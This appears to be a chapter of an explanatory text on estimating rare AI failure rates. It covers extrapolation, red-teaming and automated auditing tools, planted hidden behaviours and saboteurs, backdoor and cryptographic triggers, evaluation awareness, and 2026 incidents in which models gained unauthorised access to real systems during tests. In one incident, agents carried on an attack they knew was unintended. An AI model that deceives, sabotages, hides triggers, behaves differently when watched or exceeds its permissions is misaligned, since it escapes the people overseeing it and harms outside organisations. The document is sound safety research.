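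Even a tail of the Gumbel type is not always straight on a log scale. The normal distribution belongs to this type, but its large values become rarer at an increasing rate. One value in 100 lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, and one in 1,000 lies more than 3.09 above it. A straight line through those points, with frequency on a log scale, gives 6.1 for one in ten million, while the true figure is 5.2. Straight-line forecasts for such a tail would be too high, and the error would grow the further they extrapolate.

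### Measuring the probabilities

The method also needs at least ten test queries with elicitation probabilities above zero. A query that produces no failures in 100 replies has an estimated probability of zero, so its score is minus infinity and cannot be placed on the line. In the worked example, the tenth riskiest query fails once in a million replies. Seeing about ten failures from it would take ten million replies, and generating that many for each of the 1,000 queries would take ten billion.

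Sampling too few replies per query can also make the riskiest queries look worse than they are. Suppose each of 1,000 queries has a true failure probability of one in 1,000, and the developer samples 100 replies to each. By chance, about five queries will fail twice and about 90 will fail once, so the ten highest estimates will be 1% or 2%, ten to twenty times the true value. The researchers' experiment with sampled replies would not fully reveal this problem, because they measured the deployment queries in the same way.

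The probability of a specific sentence can be calculated without sampling replies, but it could greatly underestimate the risk, because a model could give the same dangerous instructions in thousands of other wordings. Counting replies that contain a keyword can overestimate the risk, because the word might appear in a warning. Angell and colleagues point out that importance sampling could replace these proxies with estimates of the harm itself.

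### When a different kind of failure is missing

The forecast assumes that the riskiest queries in deployment will be more extreme versions of the riskiest queries in the test. Suppose the worked example describes most of the assistant's traffic, but one conversation in 100,000 contains an odd string of characters that makes the model fail 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of containing no such string. Its ten highest scores would then match those of a model without the fault, so no curve through those scores could distinguish the two models. The developer would forecast 13 failures a day, and the string would cause another 90.

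Lakes often have a similar feature, a layer where the temperature drops sharply, and measurements taken above that layer don't show the drop.

This problem was unlikely to appear in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, because all the queries about a given substance came from one model following one set of instructions, and the researchers split them at random between test and deployment. Real traffic mixes many subjects and kinds of user. If users also change their behaviour after release, the test and deployment distributions differ, and the forecast can be wrong even without a hidden kind of failure.

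To study failures that a small test can miss, Schwarzer and Niekum told a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, to keep a password secret and gave it prompts that tried to extract the password. About 0.3% of the prompts were attacks that a computer search had optimised against the model. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one, and the forecasts tended to be too low. Learning a correction from past forecasts reduced the squared error by less than a factor of six. Such a correction can remove error that stays about the same each time, but not error that depends on which attacks are missing from the test.

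### Forecasts on real users' prompts

Schwarzer and Niekum also tried the method on 85,601 WildChat prompts labeled as toxic, measuring the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. For each of eleven models, ranging from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, the forecast from 44 test prompts was too low at some deployment sizes. At the size where each model's forecast was worst, the true highest probability was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

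These results use each model's worst deployment size, so they look worse than a typical forecast would. The test was also so small, with 44 scores, that the ten highest make up almost a quarter of the sample. The line therefore describes fairly ordinary prompts as well as extreme ones.

In a related experiment with Qwen3-0.6B, the average forecast for offensive words was too low with 1,000 test prompts but too high with 5,000 and 25,000. Each forecast was for a deployment ten times as large as the test. With 5,000 prompts, the average forecast was too high for four of the five scores tested, which also included the toxicity and length of replies. The researchers suspect that some of the scores were approaching an upper limit, but their further checks did not settle the matter. A developer cannot correct the forecasts by multiplying them all by a fixed factor, because the direction of the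 error changes with the score and the size of the test.

### Making a model easier to forecast

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its risk scores lie closer to the line. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test and a large deployment, and train the model to reduce the forecast error. This alone could make the model more predictable by making it more dangerous, so their main method uses only the training signals that would lower a prompt's risk. In the password experiment, the squared error fell by a factor of about 60, and the highest probability of a leak fell by about 40 orders of magnitude.

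The first attempts on toxic WildChat prompts ruined the models, which often replied with little but asterisks. A gentler version reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2, and the models still answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally. This approach cannot deal with kinds of failure nobody has found, because the training prompts must include the rare attacks.

### How far the line reaches

Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for deployments at most about a thousand times larger than the test. Compared with a test of 1,000 queries, the example assistant's traffic is 10,000 times larger over a day and 3.65 million times larger over a year. Jones and colleagues argue that longer forecasts need only a little more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale, but their red-teaming forecasts tended to be too high, and more so the further they extrapolated.

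They also suggest updating the forecast during deployment, which would keep each extrapolation short. If the company measured the elicitation probabilities of a million queries from the assistant's first day, a forecast for the next day would have to cover only ten times as many queries. Measuring that many probabilities would be expensive, and the next day's traffic could still contain a kind of query that the first day's did not.

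## Searching for failures on purpose

Testers use random samples and forecasts to estimate how often a model fails. They can also search for failures by trying whatever seems most likely to produce one. A single genuine example proves that the failure can happen, but does not show how often it happens in use. In a 2025 exercise with OpenAI, Anthropic looked for the most concerning actions a model might attempt if it had the opportunity, without assessing how likely such opportunities were.

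Searching deliberately can find a rare failure far faster than random sampling. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) describes a classifier trained to block story continuations in which someone gets hurt. On ordinary stories, only about 0.003% of the continuations that got past it contained an injury, so someone reading at random would go through about 33,000 to find one. At ten seconds each, that would take 93 hours. Contractors using software to help them fool the classifier succeeded about every 13 minutes. The software made them only about twice as fast, so most of the advantage came from searching deliberately.

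The developers then trained the classifier on failures like these, a method called adversarial training. The classifier became harder to fool with similar attacks, but some failures remained. Redwood Research, which ran the project, had hoped for a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never described an injury, and later acknowledged it had fallen short.

Developers who train a model on failures found by one search need a different search to check whether the training worked. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents retrain small models to reduce ten kinds of failure, using several benchmarks for each kind. The researchers then checked the best methods with automated audits that had not been used to choose them. The retrained models did better on almost every kind of failure. When the agents worked on only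 one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

### Setting up a search

A search needs a target behaviour, starting scenarios, a budget and a stopping rule. In expert red-teaming, people can adjust all of these as they learn about the model. For Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, researchers trained a model to exploit errors in the system that rated its answers. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Such exercises are hard to repeat because a team that has learned the answer cannot search for it again.

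Automated auditing gives most of this work to another model, the auditor. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is an open-source tool for doing this. A researcher writes a "seed", a short description of a scenario to try. In one seed, the auditor poses as a wealth manager whose files reveal that the AI adviser will soon be told to favour risky investments. The auditor invents the files and tools, talks to the target model, and can rewind the conversation to try another approach. A judge model then scores the transcripts, and people read the most worrying ones.

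In the first large trial, five auditor models each ran 111 seeds on each of 14 target models, producing 555 transcripts per target. The audits found models deceiving users, undermining oversight and helping with harmful requests. People still had to supply the ideas for scenarios, because the auditors were poor at inventing realistic ones.

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) tests for one behaviour at a time. A model is given a description of the behaviour, writes scenarios that might produce it and acts them out with the target model. Each conversation ends when the behaviour appears or the turns run out, and a judge then scores the conversation from 1 to 10. In a test on ten models instructed to behave oddly, Bloom distinguished nine from ordinary versions of the same models. The tenth had been instructed to promote itself, which the ordinary version did about as often.

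Cost limits how far such searches go. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) limited the auditor to 30 turns per audit and used a random 50 of 149 suitable seeds to save money. A search that stops when its budget runs out may miss failures that a longer search would have found.

### How often auditors find a planted failure

Researchers can measure what a search misses by planting failures in models. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. An investigating model questioned each target until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

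The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. Adding the best tool, which generated many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the target. The average success rate across all the tools was only 22.2% on models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing.

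At these rates, a clean audit is weak evidence that the behaviour is absent. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has such a hidden behaviour. If the audit finds these behaviours 35.5% of the time and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers the chance only to 6.7%. With a detection rate of 58%, a clean result would lower it to 4.5%. Real audits would also raise false alarms. Nine of the investigator's ten guesses could be wrong, and someone auditing a real model would have to check all ten.

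Auditing works better with more agents. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent found the hidden objective from Anthropic's exercise with human auditors 13% of the time, partly because it stuck to its early hypotheses. When many agents worked in parallel and another process combined their findings, they found it 42% of the time.

The best results are for models that did not hide what they were doing. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person and an automated auditor examined five models, three trained to sabotage Anthropic and two harmless. They identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. This is encouraging, but with only three saboteurs, the result is consistent at 95% confidence with a detection rate as low as 37%.

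### Optimising prompts

Software can also search for failures by writing prompts, scoring the model's replies and changing the prompts to raise the score. When failures are rare, a few hundred replies to any prompt will probably all be acceptable, so the scores won't show which prompts come closest to producing a failure.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, developed a "propensity bound" to provide a smoother signal. Sarah Schwettmann of Transluce explains in a talk, *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, that the method draws replies from a separate proposal model. The simplest bound of this kind uses the importance sampling ratio P(y) / Q(y), where P describes the target and Q the proposal model. If the proposal model produces only failures, the target's elicitation probability e satisfies

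ln e ≥ the average of ln[P(y) / Q(y)] over replies drawn from Q.

The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. In the earlier medical example, with six wrong drugs and two wrong doses per million replies, a proposal model that makes each mistake half the time gives a bound of 6.9 in a million, close to the true rate of eight. One that makes only the dose mistake gives a bound of two in a million. Either result could guide a search towards prompts with higher failure rates, but neither gives an upper limit on the risk.

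In a summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, Transluce reports that it searched for failures in Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models and found that some would encourage self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts. Schwettmann acknowledges that the search does not show how likely such situations are in the real world. She suggests measuring the behaviour in real user data, or building realistic simulated users.

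Optimised prompts can also be so specific that nobody would send them. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) therefore search for categories of query rather than individual prompts. One category was requests for ten short business ideas in the "grey market" for cars, meaning unofficial but legal trade. Claude Opus 4.1 often suggested crimes, such as staging accidents for insurance money. A separate model can filter out queries that openly ask for bad behaviour, so the search concentrates on innocent ones.

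Rahn and colleagues trained the query-writing models on 1.4 million public user queries to keep the queries realistic. Each search could send 102,400 queries to the target. In every comparison, both search methods found worse categories than random selection did with the same query limit. The researchers scored each category by the average badness of the replies to 16 queries, so the results show which categories are worst but not what share of users would encounter a violation.

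### Contrived cases and overlooked ones

A search may find failures that depend on an artificial situation. In Petri's simulations, some models tried to report their employer to outsiders for dumping clean water into the ocean, even though the documents described this as harmless. The researchers then changed one feature of the scenarios at a time. Models reported wrongdoing more often when they acted independently and when senior managers were implicated. Experiments like these help a developer judge whether a failure is likely to occur outside the scenario that exposed it.

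The auditor's own writing can make a scenario artificial too. Petri's auditors used the word "curious" 233 times as often as people did in a large collection of real chats. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) made the scenarios more realistic, partly by making opportunities for misconduct less obvious. Some models then took fewer surprising actions on their own initiative, but transcripts suggested that they had missed the opportunities, so their lower scores were not clear evidence of better behaviour. Anthropic has since handed Petri to the nonprofit Meridian Labs, and Petri's third version can test a model with its real standing instructions and surrounding software.

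A search can also miss common failures if it covers the wrong situations. Petri's standard seeds mostly concern dramatic situations such as sabotage. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave their investigator summaries of Petri's audits, the investigator's overall success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%. It found one tendency, withholding information that might lead to animals being harmed, in only 37 of 64 runs with the summaries, compared with 60 of 64 using chat alone. Investigators that read the summaries questioned the target roughly a third as often, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation.

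The summaries did help with a model that gave in to users who were wrong. The investigator found this behaviour in 41 of 64 runs with the summaries and 17 without them. A tester who uses only one kind of search may therefore miss behaviour that another kind finds easily. Giving the auditor more material does not reliably solve this either. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) gave Petri's auditor outside code and transcripts of the target's earlier behaviour, and neither had a strong general effect.

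### Why a hit rate is not a failure rate

A search's hit rate is the share of its attempts that succeed. Suppose a search finds a category of query to which the example assistant gives dangerous advice 30% of the time. If one conversation in 100,000 belongs to that category, the category causes 30 failures a day. If one in ten million does, it causes about one every three days, even though the hit rate is still 30%. Calculating the failure rate therefore requires the category's share of real traffic and a hit rate measured on queries like those users send.

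Hit rates also depend on the auditor. *ANCHOR* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 13.0 for harm and risk when Petri audited it, and 82.1 with a different auditor that worked with a real coding agent. Gupta and colleagues found that some auditor models barely elicited behaviour that others elicited easily. Changing how much the auditor reasoned altered the ranking of several Claude models for bias towards themselves, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently had the least.

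Anthropic advises against reading Petri's scores as absolute rates. The scores depend on how many seeds could plausibly produce each behaviour, a number Anthropic calls "largely arbitrary". Adding a hundred seeds about blackmail could raise a model's average blackmail score even if the model hasn't changed. Comparing models on the same seeds is more informative, but the results still apply only to those seeds.

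### Estimating what remains undiscovered

A tester can judge whether random testing has gone far enough by counting the failure types that have appeared exactly once. Suppose that 12 types have each done so in 50,000 random runs. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next run will show a new type is

12 / 50,000 = 0.024%.

Finding the first new type of failure would take about 4,200 more runs on average. If the runs matched the example assistant's traffic, about 2,400 conversations a day would contain a type of failure that the test had missed.

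Suppose a type has probability q of appearing in each run. The chance that it first appears in run n + 1 is q(1 − q)^n. The chance that it appears exactly once in n runs, divided by n, is q(1 − q)^(n − 1). These are almost equal when q is small. Adding them up over all types shows that the number of types seen once, divided by n, is a good estimate of the total probability of all unseen types. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) calls that total the "missing mass".

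The estimate is rough when the count is small. A count of 12 typically varies by three or four, so chance could easily make the estimate 30% too high or too low. If 50,000 runs produced no failures, the estimate would be zero, and the three-over-n bound of 0.006% would be a safer guide. The estimate also depends on how finely the tester divides failures into types, and it doesn't measure how severe the next type will be.

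Directed search violates the method's assumption that runs are independent draws from one unchanging source. If a search finds a prompt that causes a failure and then tries 500 variations of it, the same type of failure will appear many times. Few types will have appeared only once, so the estimate will be low even if few other prompts have been tried. If the search instead moves on from each type after one example, every type will have appeared exactly once, and the estimate will be high even if there are no more types to find.

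### What software fuzzing offers

Software engineers face a similar problem in fuzzing, where a program feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to other software to try to crash it. *STADS* (2018) applies the Good-Turing estimate to the paths that inputs take through the software's code, whether or not anything crashes. An input that causes a new kind of crash would normally take a new path, so the chance that the next input takes a new path is an upper bound on the chance that it reveals a new vulnerability. In one example, this bound fell from 7 in a million after 12 hours to 0.8 in a million after 24 hours. Engineers can decide in advance how low the bound must be before they stop testing.

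Counting ordinary behaviour as well as failures would let someone testing a language model learn something even from a search that finds no failures. But language models have no obvious equivalent of a path. A tester could group conversations by subject and type of reply, but a model that has answered a thousand medical questions safely could still fail on the next one. The chance of seeing a new group would therefore not be an upper bound on the chance of seeing a new failure.

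*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) proposes estimating the chance that an attacker will find a vulnerability the tester missed, provided the attacker has no more resources and no better fuzzer than the tester. It also recommends forecasting how much that chance would fall with more testing, so that a certifier can set a threshold. It acknowledges that these methods need improvement when their statistical assumptions do not hold.

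A popular assistant's users quickly exceed the limit on testing resources. The example assistant's users hold 50,000 conversations every seven minutes, and some of them will be trying to make it fail. A developer could therefore use two rules for when to stop testing. It could continue random testing until the Good-Turing estimate is low enough for the severity of the possible failures. It could continue directed search until its auditors reliably find varied planted failures and further search with different methods and starting scenarios stops producing new types. The second rule doesn't give the probability of failure in use, and the search may still miss failures unlike those the developer planted.

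## Failures that depend on conditions missing from the tests

A model might behave well until it gains access to a bank account or meets a kind of user that nobody simulated in the tests. If the tests cannot produce such a condition, running them for longer will not expose the failure it triggers. Some writers conclude that no amount of testing can show that a model is safe.

### Arvan's argument

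Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, makes the broadest version of this argument. He published it as a proof in the journal *AI & Society* and summarised it in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (Scientific American, 2025).

The argument adapts a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in the 1950s. Goodman called something "grue" if it is green when examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Before that date, every emerald found to be green is also grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. Yet the two statements imply different colors for emeralds examined later.

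Arvan compares two rules that a language model might have learned. One is to always tell humans the truth. The other is to tell them the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. Models following either rule would answer every question the same way before that date, so no earlier test could distinguish them. The date has now passed, but the argument works with any later one. A similar rule exists for every other possible condition, so infinitely many harmful rules fit any finite set of test results.

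The argument is strongest for conditions that nobody can safely create. No language model has had real power over humanity, such as control of critical infrastructure, so no test has shown what one would do with it. Researchers can simulate that control, but a model might be able to tell the difference. A model with harmful goals would also have a reason to hide them until it could act on them, so a rule of misbehaving only after gaining power is more worrying than an arbitrary rule about dates.

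Arvan applies the same objection to interpretability research, in which people examine a model's internal numbers to try to work out what it has learned. These researchers, too, can observe only the situations that have occurred so far. He concludes that harmful goals are always far more probable than good ones. In his view, society can control AI only as it controls people, through police, military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad.

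In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) cites a proof that finite observations cannot generally certify a model's alignment over an unlimited range of inputs, but accepts that developers can meet narrow goals under restricted conditions.

The missing condition can also be a change in the world. In one of Großmann's examples, a company uses AI to improve how a medicine interacts with a protein. If a new pathogen later turns out to rely on a similar interaction, the same help could become dangerous even though the model has not changed. Earlier tests could not have covered that pathogen because nobody knew of it yet.

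### What a random sample shows under any rule

Random tests can put an upper bound on a model's failure rate without identifying the rule the model follows. The three-over-n bound requires only that testers draw cases independently from the population they want to describe. Suppose the example assistant tells the truth until the end of December 2026 and lies from January 2027. If 30 million random conversations from December contain no failures, the company can correctly say with 95% confidence that the assistant fails at most once a day in December. This result doesn't apply to January, because the test included no conversations from that month.

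Testers can also create many of the missing conditions. A fixed model computes its reply from its input and has no clock, so the date can affect the reply only if something in the input reveals it. A tester can give the assistant a January date in December and see whether it lies. Testers can invent bank accounts and news reports in the same way. This approach fails for conditions that testers have not thought of or cannot imitate well enough to fool the model, which may include real power over infrastructure.

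Some evidence does not depend on observing the model. If engineers have proved that the software around a model blocks every payment above a limit, the software will still block those payments under conditions missing from the tests, whatever rule the model has learned.

### Why counting rules gives no probabilities

The number of harmful rules that fit the evidence does not show how likely training is to produce one. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope illustrate this with a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. About 10^430,096,561 possible functions give the right answer to all 992, and almost all of them get most other sums wrong. If training picked one of these functions at random, the network would almost certainly fail on new sums, but networks trained this way do learn to add numbers they have not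 seen.

Researchers have deliberately trained networks that score almost perfectly on their training data but no better than chance on new data. Their parameters are usually close to those of networks that also do well on new data, yet ordinary training reliably produces a network that does well on both.

Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, under which every possibility gets the same probability when there is no reason to favour any. The probabilities then depend on how someone divides up the possibilities. Listing Arvan's rules by date gives one honest rule and endlessly many dishonest ones, while sorting them into "honest" and "dishonest" gives each group a probability of 50%.

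In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares this reasoning to the creationist argument that working proteins are too rare for evolution to have found them. Evolution modifies existing proteins instead of assembling each one from scratch. For example, the proteins that people use to see red and green are about 96% alike, so getting from one to the other is fairly easy. Developers likewise start from existing models and human data rather than drawing a new model at random from all possible models.

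These replies refute Arvan's claim that harmful goals are more probable than good ones, but they do not show that harmful goals are improbable. The addition network did well on new sums of the same kind as those it had learned from, whereas having real power would be unlike anything in a language model's training. Training may also reward a model equally whether it always behaves well or does so only when someone is checking. Belrose and Pope expect training to favour the consistent model, partly because networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs do. This is the right kind of argument because it concerns how training works, but they develop it only briefly.

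Part of Arvan's argument holds, as a short calculation shows. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has learned to cause harm whenever some condition holds. If the condition never appears in the tests, a harmful model is as certain to pass as a safe one, so the probability is still 10% after any number of clean tests. If the condition appears in one test in a million, three million clean tests lower the probability to about 0.6%. The developer has to base the initial 10% on something other than these tests, such as knowledge of how the model was trained or experience with similar models.

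### Tests without a causal theory

Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (*Beyond Benchmarks*, 2025) raise a related objection to regulating AI through tests. They argue that tests work in other industries because a causal theory links the results to later performance. Newton's laws imply that a car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h should also protect them at lower speeds, because the forces are weaker. Theories of how body weight affects dosage let drug regulators apply the results of a trial to future patients of similar weight. Nobody has a comparable theory for models like ChatGPT, which learn whatever patterns help them predict their training data.

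One example is a talking toy that should refuse dangerous requests. A regulator tests it on requests where all the dangerous ones, and none of the safe ones, contain the word "help". A toy that had only learned to refuse requests containing that word would get a perfect score. But if a child asked for bomb-making instructions without saying "help", the toy would answer. Real models have learned similar shortcuts. Some image models tended to answer "yes" to any question containing the words "Do you see a".

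A random sample can indicate a model's future behaviour even without a theory that predicts it, as long as conditions stay the same. If one in every 1,000 requests from real children were dangerous and lacked the word "help", a random sample of 3,000 requests would have a 95% chance of containing at least one such request. Stanovsky and colleagues therefore go too far when they infer that nobody can currently know whether a benchmark of any size indicates how a model will behave.

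Their objection does apply when a developer extrapolates to new conditions. A carmaker can use physics to predict from tests at one speed how a car will behave at another, but a developer has no equivalent way to predict from ordinary chats how a model will behave with, say, a new tool that lets it spend money.

Stanovsky and colleagues propose that a person approve what the system does in high-risk uses. This would in effect rule out autonomous decisions in those uses unless there is a major technical breakthrough. For low-risk uses, developers would have to define how the system can fail and tell users that nobody can fully prevent those failures.

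Human approval has an advantage when conditions change, because the reviewer judges the case at hand and does not have to extrapolate from a test. But it protects people only if reviewers notice failures, and most testers in Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code approved a plainly dangerous command.

### Triggers that are rare in tests but common in use

Tests can include a condition too rarely to reveal the failures that depend on it. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose tests include little snow. A driver who lives in a snowy region encounters snow on nearly every trip.

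Srivastava works out how badly such a mismatch can mislead a tester. A trigger is any input that switches the model to harmful behaviour. Let ε be the share of test inputs that are triggers, δ the share of inputs in actual use that are triggers, and L how much worse the model behaves on triggers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The tester runs m random tests, sees only the outputs, and has to estimate the model's average loss in use.

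Now suppose the model is either safe or identical to a safe one except on triggers. One test misses the triggers with probability 1 − ε, and all m tests miss them with probability (1 − ε)^m. When that happens, the results are the same for both models, so the tester has to give the same estimate for both. But their true losses in use differ by δL, and no single estimate can be close to both. From this, Srivastava proves that for at least one of the two models, the expected error is at least

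(δL / 4) × (1 − ε)^m.

Take a trigger that makes up one in a million test inputs but 5% of inputs in use, and suppose the model always fails on it, so that L is 1. With 100,000 tests, the expected error is at least

(0.05 / 4) × (1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 0.0125 × 0.905 ≈ 0.011.

An error of 0.011 is 1.1 percentage points, or about 113,000 of the example assistant's conversations a day. The unsafe version of the assistant would fail 500,000 times a day and still have a 90% chance of passing the test without a failure. After a test with no failures, the three-over-n bound would be 300 failures a day, which holds for the test's mix of inputs but not for real traffic.

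Srivastava's formula also understates the minimum worst-case error. An estimate that is the same for both models must miss by at least δL/2 on average, so a sharper version of the proof gives (δL/2) × (1 − ε)^m, or about 0.023. If the safe model never fails, a tester who ignored the results and always guessed 2.5% would be wrong by exactly 0.025 for either model. In the worst case, even the best analysis of these 100,000 tests can therefore reduce the error only from 0.025 to about 0.023.

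The number of tests needed to find a trigger follows from the same probability of missing it. To keep that probability at or below η, the tester needs

(1 − ε)^m ≤ η.

Since (1 − ε)^m is never more than e^(−mε), it is enough that

e^(−mε) ≤ η

m ≥ ln(1/η) / ε.

To have a 95% chance (η = 0.05) of including a trigger that makes up one test input in a million, a tester needs about three million tests. This is the zero-failure bound solved for the number of tests. Srivastava presents the formula as the number of tests that detection requires, but the derivation shows only that this many are enough. The exact requirement is slightly lower, though the difference is trivial when ε is small. For a trigger in one input per thousand, the formula gives 2,996 tests and the exact requirement is 2,995.

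The calculation assumes that the model fails every time the trigger appears. If it fails only one time in ten, the tester needs ten times as many tests to see a failure.

The same trigger would appear almost at once in real traffic. If 5% of inputs contained it, a sample of about 60 conversations would have a 95% chance of including it at least once. A developer who replays recent conversations, or releases the model to a few users first, could find the trigger within an hour, even though three million badly chosen tests might miss it. Neither method would help if the trigger became common only later.

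Srivastava's results describe the worst case. They show that a model with such a trigger could pass the tests, but Srivastava acknowledges that they do not imply that typical models have one.

### Searching for triggers and looking inside the model

A tester who searches on purpose can choose each query in the light of earlier results. Srivastava proves a limit for this situation too, by imagining triggers scattered over the possible inputs with no pattern at all. Every new query then has the same probability ε of hitting one, however cleverly the tester chooses it. The expected error in the worst case is at least

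(εL / 4) × (1 − mε),

which is about two in ten million for the same ε, L and number of tests.

This limit is about 50,000 times lower than the one for random tests. Triggers with no pattern are on average as rare in use as in the tests, so much less harm is at stake. The result therefore does not show that a search would miss a trigger that is common in use. Such triggers usually share a feature that a tester can look for, such as snow or an unfamiliar language.

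Srivastava describes cryptographic triggers that are present in every real input but that no practical search can find. The model misbehaves only when the input carries a code that is infeasible to produce without a secret key, which is held by whoever controls the model's use and not by the testers. The proof rests on standard but unproved cryptographic assumptions, and it fails if the testers can run the model's check on their own codes. This construction describes deliberate sabotage well, but there is no reason to expect ordinary training to produce such a trigger by accident.

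Testers with access to the model's internals may be able to avoid these limits. In Srivastava's analysis, testers use a probe, a program that estimates from the model's internal numbers whether a trigger is active. The probe's quality is its sensitivity minus its false-positive rate, and testers correct its counts with Rogan and Gladen's formula for medical tests.

Srivastava calculates that, with a perfect probe, estimating the average loss to within one percentage point with 95% confidence would take at most about 990,000 samples from real use and as many from the tests. For an estimate to within one failure in ten million, that limit rises to about ten million billion. Even 990,000 is too few when triggers are rare in the tests, because the proof counts every test sample as evidence about how the model behaves on triggers. If only one test input in a million is a trigger, 990,000 tests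 would contain about one.

A probe also needs samples from real use. If a trigger causes obvious failures in 5% of conversations there, ordinary monitoring would soon detect it. A probe has a greater advantage over monitoring when the harm is hard to see in the output. But a developer who has never found a trigger has no examples for measuring how many triggers the probe misses.

### Predicting mistakes from the safe replies

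A developer might try to calculate how many mistakes a model could make instead of testing it. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, argue that this is generally infeasible. They treat a reply to a forbidden request as a guessing game in which the model makes a mistake whenever a token departs from the safest possible reply. The maximum number of mistakes that the best player can be forced to make depends on Littlestone's dimension, which measures how complicated the set of safe replies is. Other researchers had already proved that no fast method can calculate this dimension or even approximate it to within a constant factor.

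The result assumes that the model can give the safe reply and that people can influence it only through its input text, not by retraining it. The proof also relies on the randomized Exponential Time Hypothesis, an unproved assumption that some logic puzzles take exponentially long to solve, even with random numbers.

Spelda and Stritecky see an advantage in this, because attackers cannot calculate the number of mistakes either, as long as developers keep the safe replies from them. The advantage is limited, because an attacker needs only one prompt that works and can find it by trial and error, as can developers. The result rules out a fast general method for computing a worst-case number of mistakes per reply, but anyone can still use random sampling to estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use.

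### Models that behave differently in tests

Being tested can itself change a model's behaviour. Recent models often recognise conventional tests, as OpenAI found with GPT-5.2, but this affects the measured failure rate only if the model then acts differently.

Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they know they are being tested or observed. Großmann cites a 2026 experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues, who trained models on texts describing how evaluations work. The models then refused harmful prompts more often on safety benchmarks, which suggests that evaluation awareness can make a model look safer than it is. That interpretation holds only if the extra refusals were limited to prompts that looked like tests, because a model that refused more often everywhere would have become more cautious. Großmann also cites research by Kale and colleagues (2026), in which monitors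 became less reliable when agents knew they were being observed.

Even a small change in behaviour could ruin an estimate of a rare failure. Suppose the example assistant recognises 99% of tests as tests and never fails in those. After 30 million tests without a failure, only the 300,000 that it did not recognise are evidence about real use. The upper bound rises from one failure a day to 100, assuming that the assistant treats unrecognised tests like real conversations. If it recognises every test, the tests provide no upper bound.

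A model may also behave worse when it believes it is being tested. In a hacking exercise, for example, the task is to break into the target, and a model that believes the target is simulated has less reason to hold back.

### Test targets that turned out to be real

In 2026 several models attacked real systems during such exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

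According to a September assessment by Anthropic, the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. The models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, as is standard in these tests.

These cases almost reverse Arvan's worry about a model that behaves well in tests and badly outside them. The models attacked real organisations during what they had been told was a simulation. The exercises measured how well a model could attack a simulated target, and they included real targets only by accident.

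Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic's first search of its records also missed one of the four known incidents. The company had used AI agents to examine 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no more incidents. How reassuring this is depends on whether the wider search was also better at detecting them.

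Four incidents in 141,000 transcripts is about one in 35,000. The rate could be much higher among runs in which the model could reach real systems, because many of the 141,000 runs may have had no such connection. Anthropic has engaged METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

Tests can also leave out the presence of other agents. Großmann describes METR's investigation of an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents recognised that the attack was outside what their developers intended but carried on. One reasoned that the task was impossible without the attack and that its peers were already taking part. An agent tested alone would not have had the second reason.

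Not every case began with a misconfiguration. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes the company's own incidents from one that the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. The institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet.
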